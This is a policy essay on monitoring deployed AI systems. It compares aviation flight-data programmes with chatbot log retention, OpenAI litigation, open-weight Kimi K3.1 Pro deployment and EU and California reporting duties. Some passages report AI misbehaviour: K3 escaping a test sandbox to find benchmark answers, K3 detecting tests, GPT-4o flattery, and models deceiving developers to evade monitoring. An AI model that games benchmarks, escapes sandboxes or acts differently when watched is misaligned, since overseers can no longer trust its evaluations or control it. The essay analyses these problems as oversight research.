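The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying. The motion appears to be undecided. By early November 2026, outside groups were filing briefs on the main question of whether fair use covers the training, according to Law360's *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case*.

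### Unsealing the Tumbler Ridge chats

In the copyright case, the chats go to lawyers and experts under a protective order. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI tried to keep the chats from the public. On 3 December 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, with advice about weapons and explosives removed and some other narrow redactions.

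According to CP24, she found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy and that the press had already revealed many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. But the police had not asked for the chats to stay sealed, and the province, one of the plaintiffs, opposed sealing them.

OpenAI also cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts when certain service providers may disclose what their users write. The argument failed because OpenAI did not show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI also had not shown that the Act covered the shooter's second account. OpenAI or another company could still make a better case.

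Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2026) argues that the Act requires the government to get a warrant for both a user's prompts and the model's responses. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that it probably bars civil litigants from subpoenaing an AI company for the contents of a user's chats. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) treats the Act's application to chatbots as a question companies still have to work through.

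If the second argument is right, people who sue over a chatbot's answers may have to get the chats from the user. That would be easy for a user suing over bad advice. It would be much harder for the people suing over Tumbler Ridge, because the user was the attacker and she is dead.

The plaintiffs themselves asked to redact some possible sexual content involving a minor. Judge Corley refused because ChatGPT's responses to such prompts are a central issue in the cases. The chats are therefore evidence about OpenAI's product as well as about the person who used it.

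### Whether a user's own chats are privileged

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither protected the documents that Heppner, a criminal defendant, had made with Claude, although they outlined his defence. Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) notes that the court considered this a new question nationwide.

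Heppner had been communicating with an AI, not with his lawyer. The judge also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, since people "do not have substantial privacy interests" in what they tell a publicly accessible AI platform (quoted in Jones Day, *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI*, 2026).

Another judge took a different view of work product in a business dispute. Alpha Tech Lending subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of the lender's own former president, including prompts he had used to prepare court filings. The judge blocked the subpoena, and the lender plans to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. Even if the ruling stands, it protects only people who are preparing for a lawsuit, which usually excludes someone who tells ChatGPT about a violent partner or a plan to end their life.

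The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* may have strengthened users' position against the government. The decision doesn't mention AI, but Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that it undercuts the idea that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, so the decision wouldn't necessarily help users whose chats a newspaper wants in a civil case.

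### The risks of keeping logs and of deleting them

A developer that keeps and studies its logs may be creating evidence against itself. OpenAI had told the court that it had no way to search a large set of logs for the newspapers' articles. In the sanctions motion, the newspapers allege that OpenAI had already built tools to do this, in work it called Project Giraffe, and had a searchable set of 78 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI responds that those conversations come from the same data as the 20 million sample and are not a new source.

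If the newspapers are right, OpenAI was checking ordinary output for a known fault, which is close to flight data monitoring. They object to the alleged concealment, not the checking, but a cautious lawyer at another company might still conclude that it is safer not to check. Judge Wang has reduced this risk a little by declining to make OpenAI hand over or list the evaluations of this kind that it ran after the lawsuits began, though the newspapers may ask again.

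Reading the logs can also lead users to sue. Two have filed a proposed class action because people at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Deleting logs also carries risks. Once a company faces a lawsuit, it has to suspend its routine deletion of relevant records, and a court can punish it if it doesn't. Before then, it may be free to delete them, but it can then no longer learn from them. For example, Anthropic's researchers could trace the rise in risky conversations over a year only in conversations that users had rated, because the company had not kept the others.

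A company can do a lot of monitoring before it deletes its logs. OpenAI keeps its logs in a searchable form for 30 days, which is long enough to calculate monthly rates and save the totals. After that, it can't go back and check the conversations for something new. An airline that thinks of a new trigger can run it on data from old flights. But a chatbot company that discovers sycophancy in April can't find out whether it began in January if it kept only totals from that period and none of them measured sycophancy.

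The idea that the lawsuits have made AI companies keep less data is conjecture. OpenAI's 30-day limit for temporary chats predated the preservation order, which made the company keep more data for several months. Users may have moved to temporary chats to protect themselves, but the figures that might show this are redacted in the public version of the sanctions motion.

### Pilots, users and the company

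FAA rules protect people whose cooperation an airline needs, and those people helped to negotiate them. The position of a chatbot's users is very different:

| | Flight data | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the record shows | An employed pilot's | A user's and the chatbot's |
| Who negotiates for that person | The pilots' association | Nobody |
| How easily names can be separated from the record | Easily | With difficulty, because the text itself may identify someone |
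| Who would face legal action | The pilot or the airline | Mostly the company |

In the copyright case, OpenAI was the only party arguing for its users' privacy, but it had its own reasons to withhold the logs. A pilots' association doesn't have that conflict. The Times could defend its own staff. When OpenAI asked for the newspaper's internal AI chats, the Times resisted, and the court refused to order their disclosure. OpenAI complained, with some justification, that the court had protected the newspaper's private information but not that of the bystanders in 20 million conversations.

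Employees at AI companies are in a position closer to a pilot's. Some of OpenAI's testers felt the GPT-4o update was off, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to warn the Canadian police. A company needs people to write such concerns down, but a plaintiff's lawyer may later read them. Judge Wang's March order on the 88 million logs also required OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal. We can again only guess whether employees have become more guarded as a result.

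Regulators have trouble getting information too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The FAA gets aggregate data from airlines more easily because it has promised not to use the data against them.

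### Ways to protect the data

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models while people are using them, and finds that companies already run the basic technology for 15. Ansari considers the legal framework for monitoring much less developed. Monitoring individual queries also raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

A legal privilege for AI chats would help users most. If it worked like attorney-client privilege, it would belong to the user, who could waive it. People might write more frankly, and the company could then learn more from its logs. But the privilege wouldn't cover the company's own studies, so the company would still have a reason to avoid them. The privilege could also keep victims from seeing the chatbot's answers. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the user can't waive a privilege, and the plaintiffs had no part in the conversations.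 Any such privilege would need an exception for cases about the chatbot's conduct, or the company could use its customers' privacy as a defence.

Protected safety reporting would copy the FAA's arrangement more directly. A developer would agree on a monitoring plan with a regulator, submit aggregate data and fix the problems it found. The regulator would not use the data to punish the developer, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The plan would have to list the protected measurements in advance. When an industry group asked the FAA to protect any other data that airlines submitted with their flight data, the agency refused because an airline could then shield information just by including it.

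On its own, this would do little about OpenAI's current troubles, which come mostly from private lawsuits. Congress would have to go further than it has for airlines, as it has for hospitals. A 2005 law keeps certain analyses that hospitals prepare to improve patient safety out of court, but leaves the patient's medical record available. An equivalent law for chatbots would protect a company's study of how often its model encourages delusions, but a family could still obtain the conversations that harmed their relative.

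The family would still lose access to the protected study, which could be its best proof that the company knew about the danger. It may need that proof to show negligence, and one user's chats can't show that thousands of others received similar answers. The protection should therefore depend on the company publishing its rates and acting on them. A useful model is the FAA's power to withdraw approval from an airline that doesn't fix a problem, though withdrawal ends the protection only for data collected afterwards. An AI company that found a serious danger and left it alone should also lose protection for the original study. With those conditions, this seems the best of the proposals, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults and leaves victims with the most direct evidence.

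An independent data holder could keep the logs and run approved searches for companies, courts and researchers. The copyright case shows why independence would be useful. OpenAI had the newspapers inspect its training data on OpenAI's laptops, in a controlled room in San Francisco. The newspapers say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI's engineers later erased their search results from one machine. A neutral holder would have less reason to obstruct anyone, so it would draw less suspicion. But it would be another place from which private chats could leak, and without a new law, litigants could subpoena the holder instead of the company.

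Chatbots in the US don't meet condition 6, that the data are protected enough for people to cooperate. Airlines meet it only partly, since their records aren't reliably safe from private lawsuits either. But most flights never become evidence in a lawsuit, while the copyright case has turned millions of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, from people who had nothing to do with the dispute, into evidence. A legislature could protect safety studies without hiding the underlying chats from victims. It would have to protect users separately, because a promise not to punish OpenAI gives users no reason to trust the company with what they write.

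## Kimi K3.1 Pro and models run by others

The newspapers suing OpenAI knew which company had the conversation records. With an open-weight model, there may be no such company, because anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model without telling the developer.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is one such model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released it on 23 October 2026 in its own apps and through its API, which lets other companies' programs use the model. On 4 November the company published the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is among the most capable models available. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 215, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

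### One model, four routes

People can now use K3.1 Pro in four ways:

| Route | Who can hold the logs | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's app | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Moonshot's API | The customer, and Moonshot to a limited extent | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Cloud host | The customer and perhaps the host, depending on their contract | The host | The host |
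| Private copy | The owner | The owner | The owner |

In the app, Moonshot is in much the same position as OpenAI with ChatGPT. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), it collects what users type and what the model answers, stores it in China, and may use de-identified conversations to improve its models. It can delete content or close an account without notice if a user breaks the rules, under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026).

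Moonshot promises API customers more privacy. Moonshot AI's *Data Processing and Security* rules out training on their data and describes an automatic filter that blocks material such as violence and pornography without storing the original text. Moonshot could still count how often the filter blocks something, but it may have no conversation to examine afterwards. An airline that kept its exceedances and threw away the flight data would have the same trouble. (The promise not to store data is specifically about training, so it may leave room for other uses.)

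Moonshot can withdraw a model from its own services at any time. TrustList reports that the company plans to retire its older K2 models by the end of December 2026, but that won't stop anyone who has downloaded one from using it.

Cloud hosting adds more companies between a model's developer and its users. On 5 November, Microsoft (2026) announced K3.1 Pro for Foundry, its service for businesses that build with AI. Five days later it announced a version in which another company, Fireworks, runs the model and Foundry handles deployment and governance. If a travel agency built an assistant on that version, a customer's question would pass through the agency, Microsoft and Fireworks, none of which trained the model.

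Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model that Microsoft's cloud offers under a revenue-sharing deal, according to 观点新媒体's *月之暗面Kimi K3.1 Pro登陆微软Foundry 上下文窗口达100万token* (2026), a Chinese business report. Sharing revenue probably means Microsoft tells Moonshot how much customers use the model, but that wouldn't reveal what they use it for or what goes wrong.

A host's version of a model may behave differently from Moonshot's. After users of an earlier Kimi model reported odd test scores, Moonshot traced many of the scores to wrong settings. It then compared several hosts with its own API and found widespread differences, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. A fault in a host's log may therefore come from the host's software, in which case Moonshot's engineers would not find it in their own.

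Running a private copy takes a lot of hardware. The weights of K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the blog Interconnected. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a compressed version that fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Most households could not run such a server, so private copies of a model this large will mostly belong to organisations. Smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop.

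### Why fixes don't reach every copy

Weights are numbers in a file. The software that runs them usually comes from someone other than Moonshot and doesn't need to contact the company, and the machine's owner can disconnect it from the internet. Moonshot then receives no conversations, error reports or user counts. Hugging Face can count downloads, but one download might serve ten thousand employees or never be used.

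Moonshot can publish corrected weights, but it can't install them on anyone else's computer. Suppose, using invented figures, that K3.1 Pro handles 10 million conversations a day: 5 million through Moonshot's app and API, 3 million through cloud hosts and 2 million on private copies. A fault spoils one conversation in 10,000, or 1,000 a day. Moonshot's fix to its own services immediately prevents 500 of those failures a day, and the hosts prevent another 300 when they update. If operators also update the private copies that handle half of the private traffic, the remaining copies still produce 100 failures a day for as long as people use the old version, and those failures don't appear in Moonshot's own logs.

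An owner may have a good reason not to update. Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as past letters to customers. Moonshot's corrected weights don't include that training, so a company that switches to them has to fine-tune and test the model again.

Measurements of the original model may also no longer apply after fine-tuning. Kaplan's experiments with medical advice showed that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour in others. A bank that fine-tunes K3.1 Pro therefore has a model that Moonshot has never tested, and Moonshot's figures from its app are a poor baseline for it. An airline needs a regulator's approval before it makes a major change to an aircraft's design, but the bank doesn't have to tell anyone that it has fine-tuned the model.

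K3 shows how a problem can come to light after a model's weights are public and its developer can no longer take it back. Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. In August, the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to find a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking*.

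### Removing hacking data before release

Moonshot did take one precaution with K3.1 Pro that doesn't depend on watching anyone. The model had been getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept ordinary coding tasks.

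The company then tested versions trained with and without this material. Each task gave the model the source code and compiled version of a program, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in it. To succeed, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
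| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that push the frontier of hacking ability. By its own figures, the cut met that aim, because it brought K3.1 Pro's hacking ability below that of an open model people could already download. The cut also comes with every copy, including those Moonshot will never hear about.

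But 81% is still a high score, and the three-attempt limit makes the precaution look more effective than it is, since nobody limits attempts on a private copy. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of attempts and the unfiltered one on about 54%. With five attempts, the released model would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered one solves in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would still help, but by less than this.

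Someone could also fine-tune the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed. That should take more work than removing its refusals, because the training has to add skills the model lacks. But the model already solves four-fifths of the tasks, so there isn't much left to teach.

Filtering can only address dangers the developer has anticipated. It wouldn't have caught GPT-4o's flattery, or a fault that appears only after a bank has fine-tuned the model.

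### Business customers of closed models

Closed models have a milder version of the same gap. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* doesn't apply to content it processes for business customers, including API users, because separate agreements cover that content. Moonshot AI similarly promises enterprise-plan customers in *Data Usage and Sharing* that it won't train on their data.

A company that promises not to train on conversations may still monitor them. A zero-retention contract restricts monitoring much more, because the provider agrees not to store prompts or answers after it has responded. If the contract allows it, the provider can still run a classifier on the text during processing and keep the totals. But, as with deleted logs, it can't search past conversations for a new fault. Hospitals and law firms have obvious reasons to want such terms, and a wrong answer there can do a lot of damage.

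Cloud companies resell closed models too. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Anthropic's Claude. Whether the developer sees any logs depends on the contracts.

In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, so it can correct or withdraw the model even if it learns about a fault from a customer's complaint. The developer of K3.1 Pro cannot correct or withdraw a copy that someone else runs privately.

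People who work with these systems recognise the problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that a US government centre held in 2025, whose participants included model developers, cloud providers and companies that deploy models. Common difficulties were a lack of shared information about incidents and model components, and keeping logs for systems spread across several providers. It was still unclear who should do the monitoring. The report collects opinions and published work, so it can't show how often faults are missed when several companies are involved.

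### How aviation connects makers and operators

Airlines don't build their aircraft either. Boeing doesn't fly the 737s it sells or routinely receive every airline's flight data. Three legal arrangements make up for much of this.

Every airliner has a registration, so the authorities know that it exists and who is responsible for it. When a country first registers an aircraft of a particular type, international rules require it to notify the country that oversees the design, which then sends back safety information about the type.

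US airlines must tell the FAA about certain failures, such as fires and engine shutdowns in flight, and manufacturers must report serious defects they learn of. Across these reports, a fault that each airline has seen only once can show up as a pattern.

If the fault is dangerous, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change every affected aircraft. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft until their operators had inspected them.

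Nobody could produce the equivalent of that 171 for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot doesn't know who has a copy, owners have no general duty to tell it about faults, and no authority can order a fix on machines it doesn't know exist. Adopting the whole aviation system would also be excessive. An aircraft is hard to hide and takes months to build, while a file can be duplicated in minutes, so a register of every copy would mostly list the people who gave the least cause for concern.

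### What could replace a central operator

Tests before release are the only substitute that covers every copy, and they can be stricter than they are now. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed K3's hacking ability before its weights were released. One test used 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anzen Research reports that K3 didn't gain full control through any of them, although it had solved a third of Moonshot's own tasks, so results depend heavily on the choice of test. TechInformed reports that the agencies ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and that they found its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

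Better tests would include fine-tuned versions, to show what a determined person could make from the weights. Developers could also wait longer before publishing the weights. K3.1 Pro was in public use for only 12 days before Moonshot published its weights, whereas Anthropic took 30 days to begin fixing its routing bug, even with full control of its own servers. Running a model only on the developer's own services for a few months would allow much of the monitoring to happen while the model can still be withdrawn. This would delay people who want a private copy, but the delay seems reasonable for a model as capable as this one.

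Hosts are the next best place to look. Ansari cites research proposing that companies that supply computing power could keep records, verify what runs on their machines and enforce rules. He notes that fine-tuning strips out controls built into a model, while controls on the platform can survive it. A host can block a customer even if that customer has changed the weights. But hosts compete partly on privacy, and strict monitoring by some would push the worst customers to other hosts or to private copies. If misuse then declined on the monitored hosts, it wouldn't be clear how much had stopped and how much had moved.

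Moonshot has some leverage over hosts through its licence. The K3 terms, as quoted by Willison (2026), require a separate agreement from any business that sells access to the model and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. These agreements would be a natural place to require hosts to report serious faults and install fixes promptly. Moonshot has also published the tests it uses to check hosts, which take about 15 hours on two large servers, and plans a public leaderboard of the results. The tests cover tasks such as reading images and calling tools correctly, so a host could pass them and still have weak safeguards.

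Reports from deployers are useful because deployers may know what happened after the conversation. A housing charity that runs its own copy, for example, may find out that a tenant missed a deadline because of the model's advice. The EU and California have begun to write reporting duties into law. A reporting duty could be enforced against businesses that offer a model to the public, since they have customers and an address, but not against every owner of a private copy.

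People can report flaws publicly without a list of who runs the model. Someone who finds that K3.1 Pro gives dangerous advice about a drug could publish the finding alongside the weights, and anyone running a copy could check for it. Security researchers have long done this for ordinary software. Publishing is riskier when the flaw helps an attacker, because some copies will never get the fix, so the finder should then warn the developer and the large hosts first.

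Researchers could also ask willing deployers for samples of real conversations. If they found no serious failures in 30,000 independent conversations, they could be 95% confident that the rate of such failures was below one in 10,000, by the same calculation used for driverless miles. This would hold only for conversations like those in the sample, and people who use a private copy to write malware won't volunteer theirs.

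### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that a closed developer's monitoring is little use to outsiders. Anzen Research audited K3 and published all its logs and settings, so others can repeat the audit. It found that measures of misaligned behaviour and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations. Some of its refusal results reflected the hosting company's filters as well as the model. Anyone with the weights can remove that uncertainty by running K3 without the filters, whereas outsiders can usually test a closed model only as the company serves it.

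The same audit found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, inspection can't replace evidence from ordinary use, even if its weights are open.

Privacy is a stronger argument. A clinic with a private copy doesn't have to send patients' details to China or anyone else, and no newspaper can obtain them by suing the developer. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review. These benefits are real, and they arise because the conversations stay with the owner, which also prevents central monitoring.

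### Whether one operator can see and act

Moonshot's app meets condition 5, that one operator holds the data and can act on it. With Moonshot's API, and with closed models under zero-retention contracts, the model's developer can change the model but may lack the evidence that it needs changing. A cloud host may store conversations but be unable to retrain the model.

The clinic can meet the condition for its own copy. It can keep logs, rewrite its instructions, add a filter or return to an earlier version, just as an airline can retrain its pilots without redesigning the aircraft. But it has no way to learn that a hundred other clinics have seen the same mistake. Agreements with hosts and reports from public-facing businesses could make much of that information available. They won't reach an owner who wants to stay hidden, and the only safeguards left against that owner are the ones Moonshot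 built in before 4 November.

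## Monitoring duties in EU and California law and the NIST review

Airlines monitor their flights partly because the law requires it. Comparable laws for AI are new, and the two main ones are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act can require the maker of an AI system to keep checking how well it works if the system has a stated purpose that the EU considers high-risk. General-purpose models have no single purpose to check against, so their developers mostly have to report severe events. Both laws contain exceptions to this pattern, and some of these exceptions are the provisions most similar to flight data monitoring.

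### A monitoring plan for high-risk systems

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The Act also covers AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, though driverless cars come under separate vehicle law. Under the Act, the company that puts a system on the market is its provider.

Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. The data may come from deployers or other sources, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The provider must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation that authorities can ask to see.

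The provider uses the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and bias. The Act sets no numerical limits for these. Instead, the provider states how accurate its system is for the intended purpose. If the maker of a CV-screening tool states that the tool agrees with expert recruiters on 90% of applications, but the rate in customers' data is 82%, the maker has a problem to investigate. An airline starts from the limits in the manufacturer's flight manual, whereas an AI provider can make its own limit easier to meet by claiming lower accuracy.

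Article 72 is still the closest counterpart to flight data monitoring in either law, because it covers ordinary use and not just accidents. But it doesn't specify which measurements to take or how often to analyse them. The European Commission was supposed to impose a standard template for providers' monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change lets each provider fit the plan to its own organisation, but it will make providers' results harder to compare.

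### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority that supervises AI products in the country where it happened. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the system directly or indirectly led to | Latest time to report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that breaks EU law across several countries | 2 days |
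| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply these terms. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the harm to the patient counts as indirect. A misclassification or a sharp fall in accuracy counts as a malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the listed harms, so near misses don't have to be reported. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale, and the draft doesn't define "large".

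The provider must investigate promptly, and must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could make the cause harder to establish. The draft counts some software updates as such changes. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a company in OpenAI's position in April 2025 could still withdraw a faulty model quickly. It would have to inform the authorities but not wait for their permission.

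Deployers also must immediately tell the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. These reports could supply some of the outcome data that logs lack.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties probably do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

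The later start dates seem to cover Articles 72 and 73 too, though the wording leaves some room for argument. The amendment didn't postpone their chapter, so read literally they have applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so until those rules apply, the two articles have nothing to apply to. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the later dates for incident reporting. The bank still lists the guidance on Article 73 as a draft.

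Systems already on the market when the rules start may be exempt for much longer, because the rules will apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model under the exemption. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 72 for years. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but how soon depends on which changes regulators consider significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

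### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). So for now, EU incident duties apply to the developer of a powerful chatbot but not to the maker of a hiring tool.

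The incident duties cover only models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is probably large enough to qualify, but Moonshot can report an incident involving a private copy only if somebody tells the company.

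*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to comply. Developers who follow it have two days to report that a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for deaths. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for violations of fundamental rights.

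The Commission published a form for serious incident reports in November 2025 (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This offers some reassurance, but much less than the FAA's promise not to use airlines' flight data against them.

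Besides incident reports, the code calls for post-market monitoring and for developers to revise their risk assessments as new risks appear, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers are therefore expected to look for problems before a disaster happens. But the monitoring targets systemic risks, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control, and each developer defines the levels of risk it will accept. It is not clear that GPT-4o's flattery would have counted as a systemic risk. The safety chapter also covers only models with systemic risk, not the products built on them, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

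### Critical safety incidents in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that regulators need reports of harm from AI in use because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome. California's governor, who had asked for the report, signed SB 53 three months later.

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

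The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
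- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

These thresholds are so high that they would exclude the Tumbler Ridge shooting, regardless of what ChatGPT told the attacker, because it killed or injured fewer than 50 people and involved no loss of control. The EU code could require a developer to report a similar attack in Europe if the developer had reason to suspect that its model had contributed.

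Deception is the only incident that SB 53 requires a developer to report even if nobody has been hurt, so it is the closest thing in the law to an airline's exceedance. But the developer has to detect the deception first, and it might rely on the model's written reasoning, which is not an independent record.

Large developers must also send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The public sees little of this so far, because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

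Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Like airline event counts, this is a count of something that happens in ordinary use. But the law doesn't require operators to report how many users or conversations they had, so, as with the federal crash reports for automated vehicles, readers won't be able to turn the counts into rates.

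### The same biased advice from two systems

Imagine that in 2028 a company sells a new hiring tool to 50 employers in the EU. Each employer uses it on 200 men and 200 equally qualified women. The tool recommends interviews for 30% of the men and 26% of the women.

No single employer would have good evidence of bias, because with 400 applicants a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. But across all 50 employers there are 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Only the provider can see the gap across all 50 employers, and Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse the relevant data. If it also wanted to check for ethnic bias, the Digital Omnibus would let it use data on applicants' ethnicity under strict conditions, including deleting the data once it had corrected the bias.

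Now suppose managers at the same employers paste the same CVs into a general chatbot and get equally biased recommendations. The chatbot's model has systemic risk, and its developer follows the EU code.

| Duty | Hiring tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor ordinary performance | Yes, under a written plan | Only for systemic risks, which probably don't include this bias |
| Look for bias | Yes | The developer may, but doesn't have to |
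| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days, or two if the breach is widespread | Within 15 days, if the developer learns of its model's role |
| Employer must report a serious incident | Yes | No, unless the employer has in effect turned the chatbot into a hiring tool |
| Report to California under SB 53 | No | No |

The duty to report looks much the same for the chatbot and the hiring tool, but the chatbot's developer is unlikely ever to make a report. To find the gap, it would have to pick out the hiring conversations and work out which applicants were women, and no rule requires it to try. Even for the hiring tool, it is uncertain whether a gap of four percentage points is serious enough to report. The draft guidance gives the clearer example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. EU discrimination law applies to the employers in either case, but they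 would have to find out some other way that their software is biased.

An employer that builds the chatbot into its normal screening process, however, may have to monitor it. Under Article 25, a business that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider, and Article 72 then requires the business to have its own monitoring plan.

The chatbot's original developer would normally have to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That could leave the employer responsible for monitoring a model it knows little about. The exemption seems too generous if the developer knows that customers are ignoring the restriction.

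If the developer sold a hiring product built on its own model, it would need a plan, as any other provider would. It would report incidents to the AI Office, which could also order it to keep data for an investigation.

### What the NIST review found

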